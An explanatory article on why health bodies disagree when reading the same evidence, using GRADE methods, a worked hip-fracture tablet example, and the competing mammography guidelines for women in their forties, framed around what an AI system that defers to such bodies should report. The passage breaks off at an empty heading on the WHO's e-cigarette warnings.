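# When authoritative health bodies reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and what an AI system should report

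## How health bodies turn studies into verdicts

Health bodies, such as government panels, professional societies and the World Health Organization (WHO), review medical research and publish conclusions for doctors, governments and the public. They often reach different conclusions from largely the same studies. In *Screening for Breast Cancer* (2024), the US Preventive Services Task Force advised women at average risk to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two years from age 40. The American College of Physicians instead told doctors to discuss the choice with women in their forties, in *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (Qaseem, Harrod and colleagues, 2026). The College had drawn on the Task Force's evidence review, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*.

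An AI system is *deferring* if it takes its answers on questions of evidence from recognised review bodies rather than from its own reading of the studies. This policy is attractive because a panel of specialists with a published method is easier to check than a chatbot's private view of forty papers. But when a 43-year-old woman asks such a system whether to book a mammogram, it finds two conflicting recommendations, and the policy gives it no way to choose between them. Its answer should depend on what the two bodies disagree about, which isn't clear from their headline advice. They may have asked different questions, counted different studies, or agreed on every number but weighed them differently.

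A health body gets from studies to a verdict in roughly five steps, and an invented example shows where two bodies can reach different conclusions. Researchers have run four trials of a daily tablet meant to prevent hip fractures in people over 65. The trials enrolled 13,000 people in total and randomly assigned half to the tablet and half to a placebo. Over five years, 195 of the 6,500 people on the tablet broke a hip, compared with 260 of the 6,500 on placebo. Two careful panels, A and B, are advising on the tablet, and neither has a financial interest in it. Each step below assumes they have agreed on all the earlier ones.

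### Framing the question

The first step for a panel in the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) is to specify the population, the intervention, the comparator (what the intervention is compared with) and the outcomes, known together as PICO. The handbook is the manual for GRADE, the most widely used system for rating evidence and using it to give advice. A newer GRADE Book has been replacing the handbook since 2024, but it keeps PICO.

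Panel A compares the tablet with taking nothing. Panel B compares it with balance classes, because every older person in its country is already offered them. If the classes also prevent about a quarter of hip fractures, Panel A will report a clear benefit and Panel B will report no advantage. Both are right, but a reader who sees only the headlines will think one of them made a mistake.

Panels have just as much room for judgment in choosing outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues suggest that panels score each outcome from 1 to 9 for its importance to the decision, with 7 and above counting as critical, and that they choose outcomes that matter to patients, even if nobody has measured them. The scores can change once the evidence is in. In their example, a panel considering screening for a swelling of the aorta, the body's main artery, may begin by treating death from any cause as critical.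 It may then find that screening clearly reduces deaths from a burst aorta, but that the effect on total deaths is too small to detect among deaths from other causes. The panel may reasonably decide that the reduction in deaths from a burst aorta is enough, though another could just as reasonably require evidence of fewer deaths overall.

### Choosing the studies

A systematic review finds, selects and appraises all the research on a stated question, using a method fixed in advance. The method sets rules for which studies to include, and these rules can affect the review's conclusions.

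Suppose one of the four tablet trials lost track of a third of its 2,600 participants. That is a worry because people who break a hip may be more likely to stop turning up. The trial also had the strongest result for the tablet, with 30 fractures on the tablet and 55 on placebo. Panel A includes the trial and notes the problem. Panel B has a rule against trials with losses that large, so it excludes the trial and finds a smaller benefit. The remaining trials recorded 165 fractures on the tablet and 205 on placebo, among 5,200 people in each group.

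Panels can also differ over observational studies, in which researchers follow people who chose for themselves whether to take a preventive tablet. These studies can be far larger than trials, but people who choose to take the tablet may also exercise more and drink less, and it is hard to separate the effects of those habits from the tablet's. Schünemann and colleagues advise against settling on a study design beforehand, because observational evidence may be all that is available.

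### Pooling the results: relative and absolute risk

Reviewers next combine the studies into one estimate, a procedure called meta-analysis. Hip fractures occurred in 4% of people on placebo and 3% of those on the tablet. Dividing 3% by 4% gives a *relative risk* of 0.75, which is a reduction of a quarter. Subtracting 3% from 4% gives the *absolute risk difference*, which is 10 fewer fractures for every 1,000 people over five years.

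The estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, allowing for chance. With all four trials, the interval runs from 15 to 4 fewer fractures per 1,000. With Panel B's three trials, the estimate is 8 fewer and the interval runs from 14 to 1 fewer. The choice of statistical model also affects the interval. A fixed-effect model treats all the trials as measuring one true effect, while a random-effects model allows the true effect to vary from trial to trial, which usually widens the interval when results are scattered.

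Relative and absolute figures can sound like different findings. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, point out that a halving of risk could mean a fall from 2% to 1% or a fall from 40% to 20%, and that it is the absolute change that matters to patients. The relative risk tends to hold steady across groups, so reviewers usually pool that and then apply it to the risk that people run without treatment:

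absolute difference = baseline risk × (1 − relative risk)

Panels can also reach different results by applying the same relative reduction to different baseline risks. Panel A uses the trials' baseline of 40 fractures per 1,000 people and gets 40 × 0.25 = 10 fewer. Panel B uses its national records, which show only 16 per 1,000 among healthy people in their late sixties, and gets 4 fewer. "The tablet cuts hip fractures by a quarter" and "the tablet prevents 4 hip fractures per 1,000 people" are both true, but an AI system that finds one sentence in each report could easily mistake them for a disagreement.

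### Rating certainty

The GRADE Working Group, a collaboration of researchers and guideline writers that began in 2000, developed GRADE. In the opening article of *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*, Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues (2016) count more than 100 organisations that use the system or have adopted its principles. These include the WHO and Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews.

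The panel gives the evidence on each outcome one of four ratings: high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and observational evidence starts at low. The panel then looks for five kinds of weakness, any of which can bring the rating down:

- *Risk of bias*: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as the lost participants above.
- *Inconsistency*: results that scatter more than chance would explain.
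- *Indirectness*: a gap between what researchers studied and what the panel wants to know. If all four trials took place in nursing homes, they are weaker evidence about people who live at home.
- *Imprecision*: a confidence interval too wide to settle the matter.
- *Publication bias*: signs that somebody has left unwelcome results in a drawer.

BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists three things that can raise a rating, mostly for observational studies: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and leftover confounding (differences between the groups that researchers could not adjust for) that would have made the effect look smaller than it is. For example, if the people taking the tablet were frailer and still broke fewer hips, there is more reason to trust the benefit.

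Each of these calls for judgment, and the handbook's editors accept that competent people will sometimes disagree. Judging imprecision also requires someone to choose a threshold, which is a less obvious source of disagreement. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017), which is official GRADE guidance, defines a certainty rating as confidence that the true effect lies in some range or on one side of some threshold, not as confidence that a figure such as 10 fewer fractures is correct. In a guideline, the threshold is typically the smallest effect worth having, given the downsides.

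Suppose both panels accept the trials' numbers, including the estimate of 10 fewer fractures per 1,000, with an interval from 15 to 4. Panel A thinks the tablet is worthwhile if it prevents at least 3 fractures per 1,000. The whole interval is above that threshold, so Panel A keeps the rating at high. Panel B sets the threshold at 5. The interval now includes effects that Panel B considers too small to be worthwhile, so it lowers the rating to moderate.

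Reviewers can rate the same evidence differently if they set different thresholds for a worthwhile effect. Guyatt and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia, with an interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers would mark this evidence down for imprecision if they set the threshold at 10 deaths prevented per 1,000, but not if they set it at 5. To avoid that value judgment, they can set the threshold at zero and rate only their certainty that some effect exists. Hultcrantz and colleagues give the example of ticagrelor, a drug that may prevent one death a year among 100 heart-attack patients. Decision-makers in a rich country may be highly certain that this is enough to justify the drug. Those in a poor country, where the money would do more good elsewhere, might need ten deaths prevented per 100, and could be highly certain that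 ticagrelor falls short.

The choice of outcomes also affects a panel's overall rating, which is the lowest rating among the outcomes it considers critical. If Panel B counts death as critical, and too few people died in the trials to estimate the effect on deaths with much certainty, its overall rating may be low even though its rating for fractures is high.

Most readers see only the wording that goes with a certainty rating, not the rating. *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* includes a table of the usual wording, in which a treatment "reduces" an outcome when certainty is high, "probably" reduces it when certainty is moderate, and "may" reduce it when certainty is low. If an AI system drops the "may", it presents a low-certainty finding as a high-certainty one.

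### Making a recommendation

Systematic reviewers normally stop after rating the certainty of the evidence. Schünemann and colleagues say that reviews should typically not include advice, because advice needs judgments that a review doesn't contain. Guideline panels go on to make recommendations. A Cochrane review and a guideline are therefore products of different stages, and they may be compatible even if the review reports "low certainty" and the guideline recommends treatment.

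For this last step GRADE offers the *evidence-to-decision framework*, a form on which a panel records its judgments and the evidence behind them. The second article of *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues, 2016) lists twelve criteria for a panel making recommendations for a whole population. Six concern health: how serious the problem is, how large the benefits are, how large the harms are, how certain the evidence is, how much people differ in what they value, and how the benefits and harms balance. Three concern money: the cost, the certainty of the cost evidence and the cost-effectiveness. The others are fairness, acceptability and feasibility. A panel making recommendations for individual patients drops several of these or applies them differently, so it can reach a different conclusion. In the article's example, a panel protecting a health-service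 budget might restrict a new blood thinner because the older drug, warfarin, works nearly as well for patients who are doing well on it. A panel considering only an insured patient might recommend the new drug because it avoids the regular blood tests that warfarin requires.

Suppose the tablet also causes 8 extra kidney stones per 1,000 people. For Panel B's healthy people in their late sixties, it prevents 4 hip fractures per 1,000, so on these two outcomes alone it is worth taking only for somebody who minds a broken hip more than twice as much as a kidney stone. Panel A assumes that practically everybody does, and recommends the tablet. Panel B thinks people vary more, and also notes that 250 people must take the tablet every day for five years to prevent one fracture, so it advises doctors to discuss the tablet with their patients.

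Members of a single panel can also disagree about the same evidence. Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues describe a panel considering bedaquiline, a new drug for resistant tuberculosis, whose members had the same evidence summary but could not agree on whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Ten voted that they did, four voted that they did not, and two abstained.

GRADE recommendations come in two strengths. With a *strong* recommendation, the panel expects all or almost all informed people to follow the advice. With a *conditional* one, also called weak, it expects most to follow the advice but a substantial number to decline, and it wants doctors to help each patient decide. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, reserves strong recommendations mainly for evidence of high or moderate certainty. Strength and certainty are still separate judgments, so a panel can make a conditional recommendation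 on high-certainty evidence or a strong one on low-certainty evidence. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for an inoperable lung cancer. High-certainty evidence shows that this extends life by a few months, but the treatment is harsh, so a panel may well make only a conditional recommendation. No trial has compared giving antibiotics urgently to patients with severe infection with giving them less urgently, but panels would very likely still make a strong recommendation for urgent treatment.

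### What AGREE II scores

An AI system that defers to health bodies might try to settle a disagreement between them by asking which guideline is better made. A standard tool for judging this is AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation), a checklist of 23 items that appraisers each score from 1 to 7. The items fall into six domains: scope and purpose, involvement of patients and other stakeholders, rigour of development, clarity of presentation, applicability in practice, and editorial independence from funders and interested panel members. Appraisers add up the scores in each domain and convert the sum to a percentage of the possible range. Rigour has eight items, so two appraisers can give it between 16 and 112 points in total, and a score of 88 converts to (88 − 16) ÷ (112 − 16), or 75%.

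The tool can identify a guideline whose writers hid their funding or never searched the literature. But it scores how they made and reported the guideline, not whether their advice is right. Guidelines from Panels A and B could both score 90% on rigour even if the panels give the same 67-year-old different advice.

### Facts, certainty and what to do

Health bodies can disagree in three ways. They disagree *about facts* when they give different estimates for the same question, as when one panel finds 10 fewer fractures and the other, having left out a trial, finds 8. They disagree *about certainty* when they accept the same estimate but differ in how much they trust it. And they disagree *about what to do* when they agree on the estimate and its certainty but give different advice because they weigh fractures, kidney stones and money differently. Better trials could in principle resolve a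 dispute about facts, and would often narrow one about certainty. They would do little to resolve a dispute about what to do, because trials don't measure how much weight a person should give to a kidney stone. Bodies that asked different questions, like the panel that compared the tablet with balance classes, may not disagree at all.

In practice, the kinds of disagreement overlap, usually because of the threshold a panel chooses. Panel A rates the fracture evidence high and Panel B rates it moderate. The ratings differ only because Panel B thinks preventing 3 or 4 fractures per 1,000 isn't worth the trouble, which is a view about what to do, even though the difference looks like a dispute about certainty. Hultcrantz and colleagues ask panels and reviewers to state the threshold they used. If they don't, neither a person nor a machine can tell from the two ratings which kind of disagreement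 it is.

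## Mammography for women in their forties

American women turning 40 get conflicting advice about mammograms. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommends starting at 40, with a grade B. *Breast Cancer* (2024), the USPSTF's full recommendation statement, concludes with moderate certainty that screening every two years until 74 has a moderate net benefit. Writing for the American College of Physicians, a society of internal medicine doctors, Qaseem and colleagues advise doctors to discuss the uncertainty about benefits and harms with women in their forties, along with each woman's risk and preferences. Doctors should then start mammograms every two years if she wants them. Qaseem and colleagues recommend routine screening from 50.

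Other American bodies favour more frequent screening. The American Cancer Society's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women at Average Risk* (Oeffinger, Fontham and colleagues, 2015) strongly recommended starting at 45, suggested a yearly mammogram until 54, and advised that women have the option of starting at 40. The American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging recommend a mammogram every year from 40.

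The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care was the most reluctant to recommend screening. In its draft recommendations, *Breast Cancer (Update)* (2024), it conditionally suggested not screening women in their forties systematically, based on very low-certainty evidence. It added that any woman who still wants a mammogram after hearing about the benefits and harms should be able to have one every two or three years.

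The advice is for women without symptoms, a previous breast cancer or a high-risk gene variant such as BRCA1. It conflicts less than the headlines suggest. All of these bodies would let a 43-year-old have a mammogram if she understood the trade-off and wanted one. They differ on what should happen if she has no strong view. The US panel and the radiologists would screen her, the Cancer Society would wait until she was 45 unless she asked, the College would have her doctor raise the subject, and the Canadian panel would not invite her for screening.

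### One set of trials, several reviews

The health bodies share much of their evidence. According to NEJM Clinician, the College used the US review and the reviews behind the Canadian and European guidelines. *Doctor group updates guidance on breast cancer screening* (The Signal, 2026) reports that it also considered guidance from three Brazilian organisations and left out other guidelines because they had not been updated in recent years.

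The Canadian panel used the US review's findings, with minor changes, to compare screening schedules such as yearly and two-yearly mammograms. It commissioned its own review of trials and observational studies to find out whether mammograms prevent deaths. It then had a second team independently repeat the observational part, which got very similar results.

The US panel relied on a 2016 meta-analysis rather than reviewing the trials of screening against no screening again, because researchers have run no new ones. In nine trials, women aged 39 to 49 who were offered screening had a relative risk of dying from breast cancer of 0.92 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.02). That is an 8% reduction, but the interval includes 1, which means no effect. The Canadian panel pooled eight trials and reported a relative risk of 0.85 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.93).

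The panel with the weaker trial result made the stronger recommendation. The results differ partly because the panels divided the data differently. The Canadian panel applied 0.85 to women of every age, and the US panel also cites 0.85, from three Swedish trials, for women aged 40 to 74 taken together. Even if the difference were real, it would not explain the two recommendations, because a weaker result would be expected to lead to a weaker recommendation.

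The choice of trials does not explain the disagreement either. Researchers have argued for decades about the Canadian National Breast Screening Study, which the Canadian panel groups with the trials at high risk of bias. When the panel left out all of those trials, the relative risk for women in their forties moved from 0.85 to 0.87. The same exclusion matters far more for women in their fifties, for whom all these bodies favour screening, because it leaves a single trial, which found no benefit.

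### What ten years of screening does

The Canadian panel published its estimates as absolute numbers, which makes the trade-off easy to see. The figures for women in their fifties are for those who have their first mammogram at 50.

| Per 1,000 women over ten years | Aged 40–49 | Aged 50–59 | Decision threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer deaths averted, from trials | 0.27 (0.13 to 0.40) | 0.50 (0.23 to 0.73) | 0.5 or 1.0 |
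| Breast cancer deaths averted, from cohort studies | 0.94 (0.77 to 1.06) | 1.72 (1.42 to 1.95) | 0.5 or 1.0 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers, from trials | 1.95 (0.89 to 3.01) | 1.93 (0.24 to 3.86) | 5 |
| Recalls for more imaging, no cancer found | 367.5 | 365.5 | 150 |
| Biopsies, no cancer found | 54.7 | 46.2 | 15 |

The benefit is small because few women die of breast cancer in their forties. The panel's figures imply that about 1.8 in every 1,000 unscreened women would die of it over the ten years. With a relative risk of 0.85, screening would avert 1.8 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.27 of those deaths, so about 3,700 women have to be screened for a decade to avert one death. About 1,360 of them will go back for more imaging and turn out not to have cancer, and about 200 of those will have a biopsy. With the US panel's relative risk of 0.92, screening would avert about half as many deaths, 0.14 per 1,000.

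About seven of the 3,700 will be overdiagnosed. *Overdiagnosis* means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the woman, either because it grows too slowly or because she would have died of something else first. The diagnosis is correct, but she may have surgery, radiotherapy or years of hormone tablets that can't help her. Many of the doubtful cases are ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the lining of a milk duct. Nobody knows what proportion of these would have stayed harmless.

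Doctors can't identify an overdiagnosed woman, because once they have treated her cancer they can't see what it would have done. Researchers instead estimate the number of overdiagnosed women by comparing screened and unscreened groups. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so the screened group has more diagnosed cancers at first. The unscreened group should catch up later, as the same tumours grow and cause symptoms. If it hasn't caught up after many years, the surplus is overdiagnosis. This method fails if the unscreened group is offered mammograms at the end of the trial, as happened in several trials. In the trials where this didn't happen, the USPSTF found that 11% to 19% of diagnosed cancers were overdiagnosed.

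Some of the harm in the table would happen anyway if a woman waited until 50 to start screening. Later results from one trial suggest that women who avoid overdiagnosis in their forties will be overdiagnosed in their fifties if they start screening then. A first mammogram is also more likely to lead to a recall, because radiologists have no earlier images to compare it with. Women who started before 50 have about 286 recalls per 1,000 in their fifties, against about 366 for those who start at 50. Over both decades, starting at 40 therefore adds about 288 recalls and about 42 biopsies per 1,000 women, rather than the 368 and 55 counted in the forties alone.

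### How the threshold changes the wording

The Canadian panel chose its decision thresholds with patients and experts. For breast cancer deaths, it tried thresholds of 1.0 and 0.5 per 1,000 over ten years. The whole interval for the trial result in women in their forties, 0.13 to 0.40, lies below both thresholds, so the panel wrote that screening "may make little to no difference" to breast cancer deaths. It rated the certainty of this finding as low.

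For women in their fifties, the panel's conclusion depends on the threshold. The trials found 0.50 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.73. Using a threshold of 1.0, the panel wrote, with low certainty, that screening may make little to no difference. Using a threshold of 0.5, it wrote from the same results, with very low certainty, that screening may reduce deaths. The whole interval is below 1.0, so the panel can be fairly sure that the benefit is smaller than that. It is less certain at the lower threshold because 0.5 is near the middle of the interval, and the benefit could be on either side of it.

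"Little to no difference" is therefore a judgment about how large a reduction in deaths matters. A panel that thought preventing one death among 4,000 women was worthwhile would set the threshold at 0.25 per 1,000, and it could conclude from the same trial result that screening in the forties may reduce breast cancer deaths. If an AI system repeated "little to no difference" without the threshold, many readers would think the trials had found no effect.

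The thresholds also show that false alarms were the main reason the Canadian panel concluded that the harms may outweigh the benefits for women in their forties. The two overdiagnoses per 1,000 women are well below the panel's threshold of 5, so by its own standard they too make little to no difference. Recalls and biopsies, however, are two to four times their thresholds.

How much a false alarm matters depends on the woman. The panel commissioned a review of studies on women's preferences and concluded that these varied, but that a majority of women in their forties may not think the benefits of screening outweigh the harms, while a majority aged 50 to 74 may. According to the same review, most women over 75 may favour continuing to be screened, but the panel suggested that they stop because it had little evidence of benefit at that age.

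### Trials against observational studies

The observational studies in the table show a benefit more than three times as large as the trials do. In these cohort studies, screened women in their forties had 0.94 fewer breast cancer deaths per 1,000, which is close to the higher threshold and well above the lower one. Both estimates use a baseline risk of 1.8 per 1,000, so the difference comes entirely from the relative risk, which is 0.48 in the cohort studies and 0.85 in the trials.

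Trials and observational studies give different estimates of the benefit of mammograms for two main reasons. Trials compare women who were offered mammograms with women who were not, and they understate the benefit for a woman who attends because some of those offered a mammogram never went. Observational studies compare women who attended with women who didn't, and they can overstate the benefit because the women who didn't attend may have been less healthy to begin with. The true effect for a woman who attends is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

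Oeffinger and colleagues decided that new meta-analyses of the trials would not be useful because attendance had varied so much within and between them. They preferred recent observational data that showed who had been screened, and argued that well-designed observational studies broadly agree with most of the trials. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care included observational studies but rated the certainty of their results very low. This disagreement about certainty greatly affects the estimate and explains much of why the Cancer Society recommends screening from 45 while the Canadian panel hesitates until 50.

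### What the models add

The US panel found no trial designed to test different starting ages and report deaths, so it turned to computer models. These simulate the lives of many women, some of whom develop tumours that grow, spread and respond to treatment. Researchers run the simulation with different screening schedules and count the deaths. Six American modelling teams compared mammograms every two years from age 40 to 74 with the same schedule starting at 50. In the simulations, starting at 40 averted a further 1.3 breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women over their lifetimes. The Canadian panel used one model, OncoSim-Breast, for the same comparison and got 0.52 per 1,000.

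The two modelled figures can be compared with each other, but not with the trials' 0.27, which counts deaths over ten years and includes women who never took up their invitation. For screening from 50 to 74, the estimates are close, at 6.7 deaths averted per 1,000 women in the American models and 6.45 in the Canadian one. The gap is almost entirely in the forties, so it probably comes from different assumptions about younger women, such as how many develop cancer, how fast their tumours grow and how well a mammogram shows a tumour in denser breasts. The totals alone don't show which of these matters most. The Canadian figure was also provisional, because the modellers had already built a newer version of OncoSim-Breast and the panel planned to consider its revised estimates before finalising the guideline.

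The extra deaths averted would come with more false alarms. The American teams estimated that starting at 40 would raise the number of false-positive results by about 60%, to 1,376 per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. That is roughly 500 more, or about 400 for each death averted. Dividing the 288 extra recalls from Canadian screening programmes by the Canadian model's 0.52 deaths averted gives about 550 recalls for each death averted. This comparison is rough because it mixes sources, but it suggests that the trade-off is of a similar order in the two countries, though only one panel thought it worth recommending.

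The Canadian model also estimated benefits that news reports rarely mention. Starting screening at 40 meant 2.23 fewer women per 1,000 needing chemotherapy, just above the panel's threshold of 2. It also added about 16 years of life per 1,000 women, almost all of them for the few women whose lives screening saved, who would gain around 30 years each. The Canadian panel rated the certainty of the estimates for deaths and years of life as low or very low. The US panel gave its models far more weight, reasoning that trials had already established that mammograms save lives and the models only had to estimate how many.

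### Why the US panel moved from C to B

In 2016 the US panel gave screening for women in their forties a grade C, leaving the decision to each woman and her doctor. It raised the grade to B in 2024, although no new trial had compared screening with no screening. The panel cited the models and a rise in new breast cancer cases among women in their forties, which averaged 2% a year between 2015 and 2019.

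It also pointed to the death rate from breast cancer among Black women, which is 27.6 per 100,000, 40% higher than the rate of 19.7 for white women. Black women are also about twice as likely as white women to develop triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type that is harder to treat. Four of the modelling teams ran separate simulations for Black women and found that starting screening at 40 prevented a further 1.8 deaths per 1,000, compared with 1.3 for all women.

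Critics told the panel that an earlier start would not close this gap, and the panel's own figures partly support them. In those figures, 84.5% of Black women reported having had a mammogram in the past two years, compared with 78% of all women. Much of the gap arises after the mammogram, when Black women wait longer for follow-up and get worse treatment. The panel agreed that this needed fixing, but replied that an earlier start would still benefit Black women significantly. Both points can be true. The 1.8 figure is a reason to screen Black women from 40, but a weaker reason to give everybody the same advice. The panel's case for all women has to rest mainly on the 1.3 figure.

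The grade also affects what patients pay, because US insurers must cover services with grade A or B at no charge to the patient. NEJM Clinician notes that the new grade widened coverage. The panel says it does not consider cost when it weighs benefits and harms. But people who respond to its drafts know that its grades affect coverage, and some asked it to recommend extra scans for women with dense breasts so that insurers would pay. The panel declined, saying it had too little evidence to recommend for or against them. Americans can therefore tell from a grade B what the panel thinks of the evidence and that the mammogram is free, but Canadians cannot tell from a "conditional recommendation" who pays. Several provinces were already funding mammograms from age 40 or 45.

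### The radiologists' objections

In a joint statement reprinted in The ASCO Post's *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines* (2026), the American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging accused the American College of Physicians of relying on "outdated and hyperbolic information" in its 2026 advice. They warned that screening only women aged 50 to 74, every other year, could cause up to 10,000 additional deaths a year.

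The figure of 10,000 deaths is for a policy the College didn't propose, since its advice lets any woman in her forties have mammograms if she wants them. It is also nearly a quarter of all breast cancer deaths among American women, which numbered about 43,000 in 2023. Roughly two million American women turn 40 each year, and at 1.3 deaths per 1,000, a later start would lead to about 2,600 more deaths a year, even if all of them would otherwise have been screened. Most of the 10,000 would have to come from other differences, such as having mammograms every two years instead of every year and stopping at 74.

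The radiologists' more serious argument is about the size of the benefit. They say that regular mammograms cut the risk of dying from breast cancer nearly in half. This is close to what the Canadian review found in observational studies but far from what it found in trials, so the disagreement is again largely about study design. The radiologists also point out that the US death rate from breast cancer has fallen by 40% since screening became widespread in the 1980s. But treatment improved greatly over the same period, so the fall alone can't show how much mammograms contributed.

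On harms, the radiologists put overdiagnosis at 10% of cancers or less, just under the range the US panel took from trials. They describe false alarms as brief worries that another image usually resolves, and say that nearly all women who have had one still support regular screening. Someone who accepts this will find the Canadian panel's thresholds of 150 recalls and 15 biopsies per 1,000 women far too low. Women who have had a false alarm can judge well how bad it was, but most of them eventually learned that they were healthy, and their support doesn't show how likely screening is to benefit a woman who is deciding whether to start.

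The College's defenders cite the same small numbers and stress choice. *ACP Updates Guidance on Breast Cancer Screening for Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Women* (Swift, 2026) quotes Amir Qaseem, the lead author, who called screening "a personal choice" and cited a small absolute reduction in deaths and no difference in advanced cancers. Mara Schonberg, a Harvard internist, told Swift that some societies were paternalistic in wanting every woman screened yearly from 40, and noted that no trial had shown a benefit in overall mortality. But trials could miss a real benefit, because so small an effect is hard to detect among deaths from all causes, as is also true of screening for a swollen aorta. The Canadian review's estimate was 0.13 fewer deaths from any cause per 1,000, with an interval from 0 to 0.25, which is compatible with a small benefit or none.

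The Cancer Society and the US panel also disagree about how often to screen, and they appear to have read the same study differently. The Cancer Society commissioned an analysis of American mammography registries, which found that women who had not reached menopause had more favourable tumours if they were screened yearly. This supported its advice of a mammogram every year from 45 to 54. The US panel reports, from what seems to be the same analysis, that such women were 28% more likely to have a cancer at stage IIB or later if they were screened every two years, but it notes that the researchers had not formally tested whether the groups differed or corrected for making many comparisons. The panel recommended screening every two years, and also had estimates that yearly screening from 40 to 74 would produce about 50% more false positives and 50% more overdiagnoses.

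The radiologists also asked the College to defer to the specialists who diagnose and treat breast cancer. Radiologists know far more than general physicians about reading mammograms. But the decision also depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avert one death, and skill at reading mammograms gives no one special authority on that question. Radiologists also earn part of their income from screening. The Canadian panel addressed these concerns by having four cancer specialists, one of them a radiologist, advise its working group without a vote on the direction or strength of the recommendations. Its critics could reply that people who rarely see breast cancer may underestimate its seriousness.

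One possible way to resolve the disagreement is to base each woman's screening schedule on her own risk instead of giving all women of the same age the same advice. In 2024 the US panel found no evidence on whether this works better. It named WISDOM, a randomised trial of risk-based screening then under way, as a study that might help answer the question.

### Which guideline doctors follow

Doctors face these conflicting guidelines too. AuntMinnie's *'Inexplicably,' doctors support breast screening at 40* describes a survey that Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran between May and September 2016. They asked a random sample of American primary care doctors and gynaecologists whether they usually recommended mammograms to women with no family history of breast cancer, and analysed 871 surveys. At the time, the US panel left the decision to individual women in their forties, and the Cancer Society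 recommended starting at 45. Even so, 81% of the doctors recommended screening to women aged 40 to 44, and 88% to women aged 45 to 49. Most of those who recommended it advised yearly mammograms.

The surveyed doctors tended to follow the guideline they trusted most, and gynaecologists were more likely than internists or family doctors to recommend screening at every age. The advice a woman received therefore depended partly on her doctor's specialty. The survey can't show whether trust in a guideline shaped the doctors' practice or whether they trusted the guideline that matched what they already did. Few patients would have known that their doctor had chosen one guideline from several.

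### The panels have changed

The Canadian panel no longer exists. Then health minister Mark Holland suspended its work in March 2025 after complaints that it was unwilling to change its breast screening guidelines, according to CityNews' *Canada launches new preventive health advisory committee after disbanding task force* (2026). The Canadian Cancer Society and other experts had wanted mammograms to start at age 40. An external review published the next month recommended a clearer mandate, long-term funding and a more modern approach to new evidence. In June 2026 the government replaced the panel with a 14-member National Advisory Committee on Preventive Health Services, led by family physician David Keegan. Campaigners immediately asked the new committee to update the breast screening guidelines.

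An AI system looking for Canada's national position would therefore find a draft from a disbanded panel. The suspension is not evidence that the panel got its numbers wrong, because the complaints concerned its advice. A different committee could accept the figures of 0.27 deaths and 368 recalls per 1,000 women and still recommend screening.

The US panel has kept its name but has many new members. On 17 September 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, appointed eight people to its 16 seats, Reuters reports in *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026). The panel normally meets three times a year but had not met for a year. Kennedy's department had cancelled its July 2025 meeting, and a government shutdown had prevented the November meeting. Gleeson (2026) adds in *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members* that Kennedy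 had dismissed two of the panel's leaders nearly four months before the appointments.

The 2024 statement describes the panel's recommendations as independent of the US government. But in June 2025, the Supreme Court affirmed the health secretary's authority over the panel. The new members had no part in the 2024 decision to recommend mammograms from 40. If they revise it, their recommendation will also be issued under the panel's name and may again determine which mammograms insurers must cover.

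## Public Health England and the World Health Organization on e-cigarettes

An e-cigarette, or vape, heats a liquid into a mist that the user inhales. The liquid usually contains nicotine, the addictive drug in tobacco, but no tobacco, and nothing burns. Health bodies disagree sharply about e-cigarettes. In 2015 Public Health England (PHE), then England's public health agency, announced that vaping was around 95% less harmful than smoking. In 2023 the WHO declared e-cigarettes harmful and told governments that allow their sale to ban every flavour.

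### England's reviews, 2015 to 2022

PHE's figure came from a review it had commissioned from Ann McNeill of King's College London, Peter Hajek of Queen Mary University of London and their colleagues. PHE's August 2015 press release, *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review*, called 95% the "current best estimate" and reported no evidence so far that e-cigarettes were a route into smoking for children or non-smokers. The British Heart Foundation, in its *Response to evidence review showing that e-cigarettes are 95% less harmful*, listed a further finding, that vaping posed no risk to bystanders.

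The wording varied from the start. King's College London's *All evidence shows that e-cigarettes have potential to reduce the harms* gave the estimate as "at least 95% less harmful to smokers". This wording makes 95% a minimum and limits the claim to people who already smoke.

In its 2018 update, Public Health England said vaping poses "only a small fraction of the risks of smoking" and estimated that it could be contributing to at least 20,000 successful new quits a year. In the 2021 update, the estimate was around 50,000 a year, according to MedicalBrief's *WHO versus Public Health England over e-cigarettes* (2021).

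The government abolished PHE later that year, and a successor body, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, published the last review in the series, *Nicotine vaping in England* (2022). The review, again led by McNeill, still described "at least 95% less harmful" as broadly accurate over the short and medium term. But it accepted that a single number for many products and habits could be simplistic, and now preferred "a small fraction of the risks". It did not examine whether vaping helps people quit smoking or leads young people to smoke, partly because Cochrane reviewers were working on both questions. It nonetheless recommended encouraging smokers to vape, based on Cochrane's findings and data from stop-smoking services.

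### The WHO's warnings, 2019 to 2026

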